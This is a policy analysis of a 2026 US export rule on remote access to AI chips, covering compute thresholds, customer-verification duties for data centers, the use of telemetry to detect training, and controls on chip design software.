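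Memory also matters, especially for running models. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but can move data in and out of memory about 40 percent faster, so it can often serve more users. Weaker chips may not be counted at all. WilmerHale described aggregate TPP as the sum over advanced chips and listed equipment. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of only 2,368 and falls below the limits for listed chips. Under that description, 10,000 H20s would count as zero, even though their combined TPP is 23.7 million.

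A customer can also split its rentals among providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, it has 33 million TPP, slightly more than the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. The three groups are not equivalent to that cluster because, as Tom's Hardware explained, long-distance connections introduce delays that even optical networks cannot remove. But a company can easily divide other work, such as serving users, producing synthetic training data or testing many small models. None of the three providers would see the total or have a reason to apply for a license.

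The limit also burdens harmless customers. It treats a Chinese drug company that rents 800 chips to simulate proteins the same as a military contractor, although BIS exempts commercial recommender systems. ChinaTalk reported that BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year, but that figure leaves out harmless customers whom providers turn away to avoid applying.

### Other units for a limit

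The AI Diffusion Rule would have let any one recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a license, according to Mondaq (2025). The recipient would have had to certify that it met the conditions and tell BIS when it reached the maximum, and BIS would have had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (203 H100s) or more, according to JD Supra.

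WilmerHale called the new limit "notably low" because it is less than half of this allowance, and expected more companies to exceed it. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a data center without restricted customers can never exceed the new limit, however many chips it buys, but could have used up the old allowance with one large order. The yearly allowance would therefore have required more licenses for harmless buyers, unless another exception covered them. It would also have let a recipient accumulate about 5,100 H100s by importing the maximum for three years, and a recipient that controlled several companies might have claimed an allowance for each.

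A regulator could instead limit chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use. Providers already measure these for billing. A limit of 1.64 million H100-hours would equal 758 chips for 90 days, and BIS could convert hours on other chips using their TPP. This would cover a customer who rents 757 chips for a year and exempt one who rents 800 for a day. But it would cover a shop running a customer-service chatbot on 200 H100s all year, which takes 1.75 million chip-hours. A customer could still avoid the limit by dividing its hours among providers.

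Chip-hours are also a poor basis for an export control. A supplier must decide whether it needs a license before it ships. At that point it can see from a contract how many chips a tenant will get, but it can't know how many hours the tenant will use. A chip-hour limit would work better as a duty on the provider, which could stop the service when a customer reached the limit. BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act, or a similar law, to impose that duty on the service itself.

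Limits on the operations used in a single training run come closest to measuring the model that worries BIS. The AI Diffusion Rule used such a limit, 10^26 operations, to control the weights of closed models. A customer with 758 H100s, the new limit, would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. Doing so in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times as many. A limit of 10^26 operations would cause few needless licenses, but it would have missed DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with one-thirtieth of that number. It would also miss companies that only run models or adapt existing ones. A lower limit would cover more of these projects, but providers would have to know which calculations belong to one training run, and a customer could divide the run among several accounts.

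BIS's 2024 proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, would have required American companies to report any AI training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. The connection condition excludes scattered chips, which TPP does not. But a cluster that powerful would need about 100,000 H100s, so these thresholds would be far too high for a control on rentals.

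Capacity is the most practical of these units for a rule that depends on shipments, because a supplier can check it in advance. BIS could reduce the needless licenses by adding a minimum rental period, though it would then have to count repeated short rentals together. A company that splits its purchases among unrelated providers is harder to deal with because, whatever the unit, someone would have to establish that the providers' customers are the same company.

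## What a provider must find out about its customers

The 12 million TPP limit and the 50 percent test both depend on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a data center operator cannot tell from its servers. The operator sees an account name, a payment and programs arriving over the internet. It has to trace the account to a company, the company to its owners, and the owners to a country. Banks have long made similar checks before opening accounts, and BIS uses their term, "know your customer".

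### The steps of the check

The provider first establishes who is signing the contract. It checks the customer's registration papers against the public company register and confirms that the signatory may act for the company. If the customer is a broker who will rent the computing power to others, the provider also has to learn about the broker's customers.

The provider then traces the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent, the company that no other company controls. It needs evidence of where that company's executives work, because the registered address may be only a lawyer's office. Shareholdings don't always show who is in control, since an investor with 20 percent of the shares may have the right to appoint most of the directors.

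The operator must also ask who the customer is buying for, since BIS considers whether a permitted customer is training models for a restricted company or supplying it with them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that operators may have to amend their contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to do the same with their own customers. Katten recommended getting written statements of the intended use, banning resale to restricted companies, and reserving the right to audit customers or cut off their access.

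Next, the operator compares the names it has found with the government's lists, including the Entity List and OFAC's list of blocked persons. BIS also keeps an Unverified List of parties it could not check. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, BIS can list a company if, for example, it cannot locate the company or the company fails to show what became of its goods. Software can screen names in seconds, but it finds only those that an agency has already listed. An ordinary Chinese online retailer may be on no list, but it is still a restricted company because it is headquartered in China.

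The operator records its evidence and repeats the check when a customer's ownership or use changes. It also needs to keep a running total of the computing power that each group of related customers can use across linked sites. Katten recommended comparing this total with the 12 million limit.

### Who must do it

Before November 2026, exporters could usually rely on what a customer told them. In its standing guidance, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs or a buyer who declines installation included in the price. An exporter that sees no red flag generally has no duty to verify what the customer says.

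The November 2026 rule adds such a duty for chips going to foreign data centers. Under a note to § 744.24 that National Law Review quotes, a supplier "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The information must cover whether any of the data center's customers is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from Macau or a D:5 country.

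If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, apply for a license, or give up the sale. Under the EAR, "knowledge" already included awareness that something was highly probable, and deliberate ignorance was already no defense. The presumption goes further because missing information triggers it even if nothing else about the deal looks wrong. BIS therefore treats an honest operator whose national privacy law forbids disclosure the same as one hiding a Chinese tenant.

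The duties fall on each company as follows:

| Company | What it must find out | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Whether the data center serves, or will serve, restricted companies above the limit | Get a license if so; if it ships without one, warn the recipient in writing that a later change of use needs BIS's permission |
| Server maker or hardware reseller | The same, for whatever it ships onward | The same |
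| Data center operator | Who its customers are, who owns and controls them, and whom they serve | Get a license before a change to restricted use; answer its suppliers' questions |
| Reseller of computing time | Probably nothing under § 744.24 itself if it holds no chips | Meet the terms of its contract with the operator; avoid helping anyone else break the rule |

A server maker can't avoid the controls by assembling its machines abroad. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content doesn't apply if the maker knows of a prohibited use "at any point in the chain", as Holland & Knight quote the rule. A maker that sells through a distributor depends on the distributor to name the data center and pass on the data center's checks.

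If the use changes after delivery, the operator needs the license, not the supplier, but National Law Review advised suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect such a change. A supplier that later sells more chips to the same site will have to ask about use again anyway.

Sellers must also identify ultimate parents to use the exemption for American buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and the three other countries now subject to licensing. Their monthly reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, and give the quantity and computing power of the chips. The exemption gives Chinese companies a reason to use an American front. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) cites a CBS News report that Nvidia had sold advanced chips to companies that were American-owned on paper but under Chinese control.

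BIS has not defined "sufficient." A chip seller could ask for the data center's full customer list, but some sellers also rent out computing power, and in those cases the operator would be giving the list to a competitor. An independent auditor could instead read the list and certify that no customer is restricted. That would protect the operator's business secrets, though the seller would still need enough detail to satisfy BIS if it asked how the auditor reached that conclusion.

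Lenders have begun making their own checks. Citing Bloomberg, The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии* reported that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks had asked data center clients to say who uses their chips and prove that they comply with the new rule. Lenders also froze preparations for a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for the Chinese company ByteDance. A bank can refuse a loan on suspicion alone, so it may get answers that a chip seller eager to close a sale would not insist on.

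### A Singapore startup

Suppose a data center in Malaysia with 5,000 H100s gets an order for 1,000 of them, or 15.8 million TPP, from a reseller in Singapore. The reseller's client is a Singapore startup that trains language models. A Cayman Islands holding company owns the startup. The founders, who live in Singapore, own 55 percent of the holding company, a Chinese internet company owns 22 percent, and investment funds own the rest. The order is for a fifth of the site, so the 50 percent test is not an issue.

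The Cayman address is little help in determining whether the startup is restricted. If the holding company's executives work in Singapore and no shareholder controls the company, the startup's ultimate parent is headquartered in Singapore. The startup is then not restricted, and the operator can serve it without a license unless the computing power is for someone else. If the executives work in Shenzhen, the startup is restricted, and the order exceeds the limit.

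The Chinese investor is harder to assess because law firms describe the rule differently. Jones Day wrote that it covers entities "owned or controlled by" Chinese individuals or companies, whereas most of the other firms limit it to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a restricted place. The narrower description matches BIS's summary, under which a 22 percent stake alone would not make the startup restricted. But the note's question about ownership and control states no minimum share, so the data center should disclose the stake when its supplier asks. Holland & Knight thinks the note widens the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. On that reading, the stake would make the startup restricted if it came with the power to choose the startup's chief executive.

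The answer could also depend on the startup's own clients. If the startup sets aside 100 of the chips to train a model for a Chinese bank, the operator could reasonably count 1.6 million TPP as being for the bank. If it uses all 1,000 chips to train one general model and supplies it to the bank, the whole 15.8 million arguably counts, even though the bank is only one of fifty clients. The operator should therefore ask how the startup plans to sell the model as well as how it plans to train it.

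| Fact | Evidence the operator can get | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Where the Cayman company has its headquarters | Office lease, payroll, addresses of executives | Who makes the decisions in private |
| Whether the Chinese investor has control | Share register, shareholders' agreement | Side agreements, or shares that others hold for the investor |
| Whom the startup serves | Client contracts, a signed statement | Contracts it conceals, or where the model goes after download |
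| Who else uses the reseller's chips | The reseller's client list, an audit | Clients who share their accounts with others |

The control depends on what the supplier or operator knows. If the startup lies convincingly and the operator checked carefully, the operator has probably not broken § 744.24, but the restricted company still gets the computing power. The operator can at least make lying riskier, for example by paying an auditor to visit the startup's office and cutting off customers who gave false answers.

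The startup's status can also change during the contract. If the Chinese company buys the founders' shares a year later, it will own 77 percent and the startup will become restricted. The operator would then need a license to keep supplying the startup above the limit, but may learn of the purchase only from the news. A clause requiring the startup to give 60 days' notice of any change of control would help, although BIS might take longer than that to decide on the license.

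### How BIS arrived at these duties

Many of these questions first appeared in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025). Its 11 red flags include a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and one whose orders rose sharply afterward. Others concern customers that are hard to locate, such as a company that has almost no online presence, gives a virtual office as its address, or won't say where its parent company is. A data center that can't affirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips is also a red flag.

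The last of the 11 is a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, which anticipates the November 2026 rule. BIS also advised sellers to examine ownership, get signed certifications about end users and end uses, and visit data centers or use independent auditors. But the license requirements the guidance described for AI training applied only if the seller knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November rule has no such condition, so a seller has to find out about ordinary Chinese businesses too.

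Some of the red flags are weak evidence of smuggling. Most AI startups, for example, received no advanced chips before October 2022 because the companies didn't exist yet. A seller that treated every new company as suspect would spend most of its effort on honest customers, while a smuggler could buy an older company with a respectable history. These signs are more useful in combination, for instance when a two-month-old company with no website orders $50 million of servers.

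The January 2026 policy on the H200 requires a different judgment, because BIS excludes military and blacklisted users instead of every Chinese company. Knowing that a customer's parent is in Beijing is therefore not enough, and the Chinese buyer must also find out whether the customer serves the military. The license applicant must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures to BIS, which can then object before any chip leaves the United States.

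The applicant must also verify that a buyer that rents out the chips will not give prohibited users remote access to any algorithm trained on them. This closes an obvious loophole in the customer check, but it also means the buyer has to screen the users of finished models. BIS estimated that a license application takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, which almost certainly doesn't include much of this work.

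### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have applied directly to American cloud companies. It was based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers. Hackers rent American servers because their traffic then looks domestic, and they can abandon a server before investigators find out who rented it.

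Each US provider of IaaS would have needed a written program for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Providers would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from. They would have had to certify their programs to Commerce every year and make their foreign resellers run similar ones. Commerce could have exempted providers that had good programs for deterring abuse. It could also have forbidden or restricted accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

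A separate part, from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, would have required providers to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that serious hackers would pass the check with stolen identities or break into an honest customer's account. They also argued that foreign customers would move to European or Asian providers that asked fewer questions, and that American companies could not police resellers abroad. They worried about the AI reports because a provider would have to know what its customers were training. The first objection is persuasive for hackers, who need only a few cheap servers for a few days. It is weaker for a company that wants a thousand AI chips for months, because a stolen identity is much harder to keep up through contract negotiations and large monthly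 payments.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the AI reports. He kept the 2021 order, and a March 2025 government notice on GovInfo listed it among the measures of a continuing national emergency. A later administration could therefore revive the identity checks without new legislation. They would be most useful for data centers in Virginia, where § 744.24 doesn't apply and so doesn't require operators to find out who their Chinese customers are.

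### What bank checks suggest

Researchers proposed KYC for AI computing power before Commerce did. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended checks only above a high threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than banning chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and can stop the service at any time.

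The November 2026 rule includes the threshold but not the regular reporting. A data center passes its findings to its chip supplier, and BIS may not see them unless it asks. Banks, by contrast, must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which can notice that the same person controls accounts at three banks. A similar office for computing power could notice when a company splits its rentals among several providers, which no single provider can see.

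Banks also have a clearer standard for ownership. Since 2018, American banks opening an account for a company have had to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it, plus one person who controls it. The Singapore startup's Chinese investor, with 22 percent of the parent, would fall below that threshold. FinCEN is reconsidering parts of the rule, including how often banks must collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

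There is evidence that such checks often fail. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as clients and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in over 180 countries. These firms often have to make the same checks as banks. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, so a customer's parent company may be better documented if it is registered in the Cayman Islands than in Delaware.

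Large banks fail too, despite having inspectors and large compliance departments. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, it had left 92 percent of its transaction volume without automatic monitoring for six years. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of criminal money flowing through the financial system. That figure shows that a great deal of money gets through, though it doesn't measure how many criminals the checks deter.

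There is some evidence that stricter checks have an effect. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams studied rules that Colombia introduced in 2008. Deposits fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that the rules made it harder for criminals to use the banks. The banks that lost these deposits then lent less in other towns, and businesses there suffered.

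Checking the buyers of computing power should be easier than checking bank customers in one respect. A large bank has millions of customers, but few companies in the world rent more than 758 H100s at once, so an operator can spend days on each. However, a bank usually faces a supervisor in its own country who can inspect its files, whereas a data center in Malaysia answers to BIS, which has few staff abroad and needs the host government's cooperation. The Insider reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said his country does not enforce American export controls, although he doesn't want it to be used to evade them.

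### Privacy and small providers

Customers have good reasons not to want providers to collect passports and ownership records, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. A dissident who rents a small server under a false name may be hiding from the kind of state that BIS is worried about. The 2024 proposal was most open to this objection because it had no minimum size and would have covered a foreigner renting a server for five dollars a month.

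The objection is much weaker against checks on large rentals. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month, and hardly any private individual spends that much. An operator could limit the intrusion further by recording that it saw a document instead of keeping a copy, though BIS or the chip supplier might then doubt that the check took place. But a company can split a large rental into small ones. To catch this, the operator would have to check smaller customers too, and the lower the threshold, the more people it would check who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

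Small providers worry about the cost of these checks. If tracing a customer with a Cayman parent takes an analyst 20 hours at $75 an hour, the check costs $1,500. That is trivial for a contract worth $1.1 million a month but would wipe out the profit on one worth $1,000. A provider with 500 H100s can't exceed the 12 million limit by itself, which should free it from most of the work, but the 50 percent test has no minimum size and the provider's chip supplier must still ask about the provider's customers. BIS could solve much of this problem by adding a minimum to the 50 percent test and accepting a short certificate from providers too small to reach the limit.

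Without such relief, a small provider's cheapest course is to turn away anyone with a Chinese investor, a Chinese founder or a complicated ownership structure. Banks have responded similarly to money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them cost more than their business was worth. Every provider might refuse the Singapore startup, even if it is legitimate.

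## What a provider can tell about the work being run

Under the November 2026 rule, an operator has to know not only who its customers are but also something about what their programs do, usually without reading those programs. BIS exempts computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, but it counts a permitted customer's computing power if that customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company.

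### What an operator can measure

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the records that cloud companies keep. Providers know how many chips a customer rents and for how long because they bill on these figures, which customers can hardly falsify. They also record power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the service running well. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Cloud services are normally designed so that providers can't inspect a customer's code or data.

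These records can reveal training because training follows a regular cycle. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, calculate how to adjust its weights, exchange results and make the adjustment. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results. The cycle repeats about once a second, and in a large training run thousands of chips go through it together.

Serving a model (running it for users) is less regular than training it, because requests arrive whenever users send them. In Microsoft's data centers, Patel and colleagues found that chips training models reached peak power together and left only about 3 percent of the power supply to spare, compared with 21 percent for serving, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). Duration is another clue, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that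 keep thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months.

Four research groups have tested such signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the power supply of a whole data center. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work at Huawei Cloud, uses records of network traffic, which show which machines exchanged data and how much.

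| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip | 98.2 percent accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs | 97 percent accuracy in separating training, serving and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute power readings | Detection of at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate |
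| Jiang and colleagues | One minute of traffic among 2,880 chips | Identification of 19 separate training jobs, which the customers helped to confirm |

The evidence is weaker for large commercial data centers than these percentages suggest. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with at most eight data center chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, and their method detects any load with a similar rhythm, even if it isn't training. Jiang and colleagues did use a large working system, but its customers used it to train models. They showed that an operator can work out which chips belong to which job, but not that it could tell a training job from a service with many users.

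Even a small error rate can make most flags wrong when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. If an operator runs 1,000 jobs and 10 of them are training, checking each job once would flag about 10 training jobs and 30 others, so three out of four flags would be wrong. Watching for longer should remove some of these errors, but not those caused by a harmless program that always resembles training.

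### Disguised and mixed work

A customer can also disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of training under the hardest disguises when it had not been trained on those disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99 percent of training under three of their four disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra check raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

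However, disguising a training run makes it slower or more expensive. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hid up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93 to 267 percent more computing power. At that rate, training that would cost $1.1 million in rent would cost between $2.1 million and $4 million.

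All this assumes the readings are genuine. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually has no control over the underlying system, but one who rents a whole server may control the software that reports the chip's counters. In that case, the operator can still use its own power meters and network switches. BIS and the chip seller have a harder problem if they distrust the operator, because the operator can forge counter readings or replay old ones. An outside inspector could install a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, but would need access to the building and probably a continuing presence there.

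Training and serving are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights, so much of the work looks like serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because models now become more capable when they use extra computing power while answering. Number format is not a dependable clue either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that developers have trained large models with the low-precision numbers that people often associate with serving.

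An operator doesn't need to separate the two for the 12 million TPP limit, because BIS counts computing power for both. The distinction is more useful for checking what a customer has said.

### Encryption and signed statements

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it. Confidential computing uses hardware protections to keep the operator from reading the data during the calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection on the processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the links between chips. The operator can run the work but cannot read or alter it. With the right configuration, serving a model this way is almost as fast as serving it normally, so customers have little reason not to use it.

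Two papers describe the memory protection differently. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory and the direct links between chips unprotected, and that the Blackwell generation encrypts both. *CloakLM* (2026) says memory on both generations is access-controlled but not encrypted. The difference matters to someone who can tamper with the hardware, but in either case the operator's software can't read a customer's model from the chip's memory. The operator would therefore be unable to use one direct test for training, which is to watch whether the weights in memory keep changing.

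Confidential computing doesn't hide the number of chips, how long they are rented or how much power they draw. Heim and colleagues suggest it could also help with oversight by letting customers prove certain facts about a program without revealing the rest. A customer might show, for example, that its chips ran only a program that an auditor had approved. Someone would still have to read that program first and decide whether it was what the customer claimed. As of 2024, the tools for such proofs needed more development.

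Until such proofs are practical, operators depend on signed statements of use. These can cover things that no meter can measure, such as who will receive a model, and the operator can compare them with its records. If a customer signs that it will only serve a chatbot, but 800 chips show the steady pattern of a training run for three weeks, the operator has good reason to ask questions. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that a customer's name, address and certification may no longer be enough, and that exporters may also need reliable information about the intended computing.

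### The exemption for recommender systems

Under the definition Holland & Knight quotes, an AI tool qualifies for the exemption only if it is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to choose which commercial products, services or content to show people, and in what order. It must base those choices on what users have done or bought, or on the attributes of the items. The exporter must submit an online report with the details that § 744.24(b)(2) requires.

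WilmerHale adds that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. BIS exempted recommenders because it considers them less of a national security threat. A program that ranks shoes is hard to use for anything else, whereas a language model that answers questions about shoes may also be able to write malicious code. The reasoning is less convincing for social media, because BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI and a recommender can determine which posts millions of people see.

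It is unclear whether the exemption covers newer recommenders. Some use the same kind of neural network as a chatbot to predict which existing product a shopper will choose next, and others use a language model to interpret product descriptions. Neither creates new content for the shopper, so both seem to fit WilmerHale's description of the exemption. But The Legal 500 describes the exemption as unavailable to systems "incorporating generative models", which could exclude both. BIS should settle this in the final rule, because companies can't design their recommenders around conflicting readings of the definition.

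In one hypothetical case, a Chinese-owned shopping site rents 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, at a data center in Thailand and uses them all to rank products. The exporter has reported this to BIS, so the exemption applies. The company now wants to move 50 of the chips to a chatbot that helps shoppers choose. The chatbot falls outside the exemption because it writes new sentences, even if it only talks about the site's products.

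The other 950 chips' exemption depends on whether the exclusivity requirement applies to the computing power or to the whole data center. Holland & Knight describe the exemption as covering the computing power that a data center provides exclusively for recommenders. On that reading, only the chatbot's 50 chips, which total 0.8 million TPP, count toward the limit, so nobody needs a license. WilmerHale writes that the exemption applies when the data center provides computing power "only for" a recommender. Read strictly, that would make all 15.8 million TPP count, and the operator would need a license before starting the chatbot.

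The first reading fits BIS's reasons better, since a recommender doesn't become more dangerous when a chatbot runs on the next rack. But under that reading, the recommender's chips are left out of the count only if they run nothing else. If both programs share all 1,000 chips, with the chatbot using whatever capacity the recommender leaves free, the whole cluster counts. The site should therefore put the chatbot on its own servers under a separate account, and the operator should ask BIS which reading it accepts.

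The operator could use its network records to check that the two groups of chips work separately. It would be much harder to confirm that the 950 chips run only a recommender, because none of the four classification methods has a category for recommenders. Companies also retrain recommenders on new data, so a training rhythm would be normal and would not show that the site had begun training a language model. The operator would have to rely on the site's signed statement or pay an auditor to examine the software.

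### Models trained for someone else

The duty concerning models made for a restricted company applies even if the permitted customer only takes part in the training, according to Holland & Knight. An operator can observe some of the facts involved, but seldom the ones that connect the work to the restricted company:

| Question | What the operator may see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
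| Is the customer training a model? | Power draw, network traffic and chip readings | Small or well-disguised runs |
| How much computing power does each job use? | The chips that work together, and for how long | Which client the job is for |
| Is another company taking part? | Regular traffic to machines elsewhere | What the traffic contains, or who controls those machines |
| Does a restricted company receive the model? | The size and destination of outgoing files | The contents of encrypted files, or later deliveries from another place |
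| Does a restricted company use the model on the customer's servers? | The volume of incoming requests | The customer's own list of users |

Suppose a permitted customer in Singapore trains a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model is a file of about 140 gigabytes. The provider might notice a transfer of that size to Shenzhen, although an encrypted backup could look the same. The provider would notice nothing unusual if the customer sent the file to its own office in Singapore and passed it to a Chinese client a month later.

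The operator can learn more when the customer discloses a restricted client. If the customer states that only 100 of its 1,000 chips run work for a Chinese bank, the operator can use a method like Jiang and colleagues' to check whether those 100 chips form a separate job. It still has to rely on the customer's or an auditor's statement that the other 900 run work for someone else.

The legal duty does not cover every hidden fact, because it depends on what the supplier knows or has reason to know. Morrison Foerster describes this knowledge as what the supplier knows "at the time of the transaction". A supplier that ships chips in December has therefore not broken § 744.24 merely because the data center's customer finds a Chinese client in March.

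Because the duty depends on knowledge, operators have a reason not to monitor their customers' work. Monitoring produces warnings, many of them false, and BIS could later cite an ignored warning as evidence of knowledge. An operator without monitoring has fewer warnings to explain, though it can't legally avoid learning the truth on purpose. BIS could reduce this problem by stating that it will not presume an operator knew of a violation if the operator investigated a warning, found nothing wrong and recorded its reasons.

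## Controlling chip design software through licenses and keys

Companies that sell electronic design automation (EDA) software can cut off a customer much as a cloud provider can, even though the software runs on the customer's own computers. The software checks for a valid digital key before it starts, and when the key expires, the customer has to ask the seller for a new one.

### How engineers design a chip

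An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, which is too many for engineers to draw by hand. They start by writing register transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data should move through the chip at each tick of its clock. Synthesis software turns this code into a network of simple logic circuits. Other programs place those circuits on the chip, wire them together, and estimate how fast the result will run and how much power it will use. Engineers also simulate the design to find errors before manufacturing.

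The finished layout goes to the foundry, usually as a GDSII file. The foundry uses it to make photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit on silicon. Light rounds off corners and thins fine lines, so another program distorts the pattern in advance to compensate, as the Spanish technology site Xataka explained.

The design tools also need data on what a particular factory can make. Each foundry gives its customers this data in a process design kit, a set of files that describe its transistors and the rules a layout must follow. A designer who switches foundries has to redo much of the layout with a different kit.

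Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for chip design software, also called electronic design automation (EDA). Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens is German, but it bought the American company Mentor Graphics in 2017, so US law covers much of its software too. Together the three held more than 70 percent of China's EDA market in 2025, according to a Reuters figure cited in Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). They are hard to displace because a design error can delay a customer by months and require millions of dollars in new masks. Customers therefore prefer tools that their foundry has already tested, and foundries focus their testing on the tools that most customers use.

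If these companies cut off a customer, it loses several things at different speeds:

| What the customer loses | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New and renewed keys | The programs stop working when the current keys expire |
| Updates | Errors stay unfixed, and old versions may not work with a foundry's newer data files |
| Technical support | Engineers must solve problems with the tools themselves |
| Ready-made circuit designs, which the industry calls IP | The customer must design standard parts, such as memory connections, or buy them elsewhere |

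Process design kits come from the foundry, so a customer may still be able to get them, but a kit for a new process is of little use without tools that can read it.

### From one kind of transistor to every customer in China

In August 2022, BIS placed export controls on design software for gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current on and off completely surrounds the current's path, which reduces leakage. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) described this transistor design as key to manufacturing at 3 nanometers and below. (These figures name generations of chipmaking and no longer measure any part of the chip.) Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the control in December 2021.

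The license requirement took effect on October 14, 2022. It covers software "specially designed" for these transistors that either takes a design from RTL to GDSII or optimizes its power or timing. BIS conceded that it might be difficult to tell which programs qualify, because companies don't sell design software by transistor type. It asked the industry which features were particularly suited to these transistors.

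Even if this control had been perfectly clear, it would have done little to restrict the design of AI chips like those of the time. Nvidia's H100 and H200 use an older kind of transistor than the one the control covered, so a Chinese company could have designed a similar chip without the controlled software.

A separate end-use control covers that case. Any design software subject to the EAR needs a license if the seller knows the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Covington lawyers explained this at a June 2026 webinar of the ESD Alliance (2026), the EDA industry's association. For processors, "advanced" means roughly 16 nanometers and below. The control doesn't cover a Chinese company that plans to have its chip made in Taiwan, and a seller may not know where production will take place.

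In December 2024, BIS added to its export controls software for packaging several chips together and software for dividing a circuit pattern among several exposures. Chinese factories need the second kind because they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which can print many fine patterns in a single exposure.

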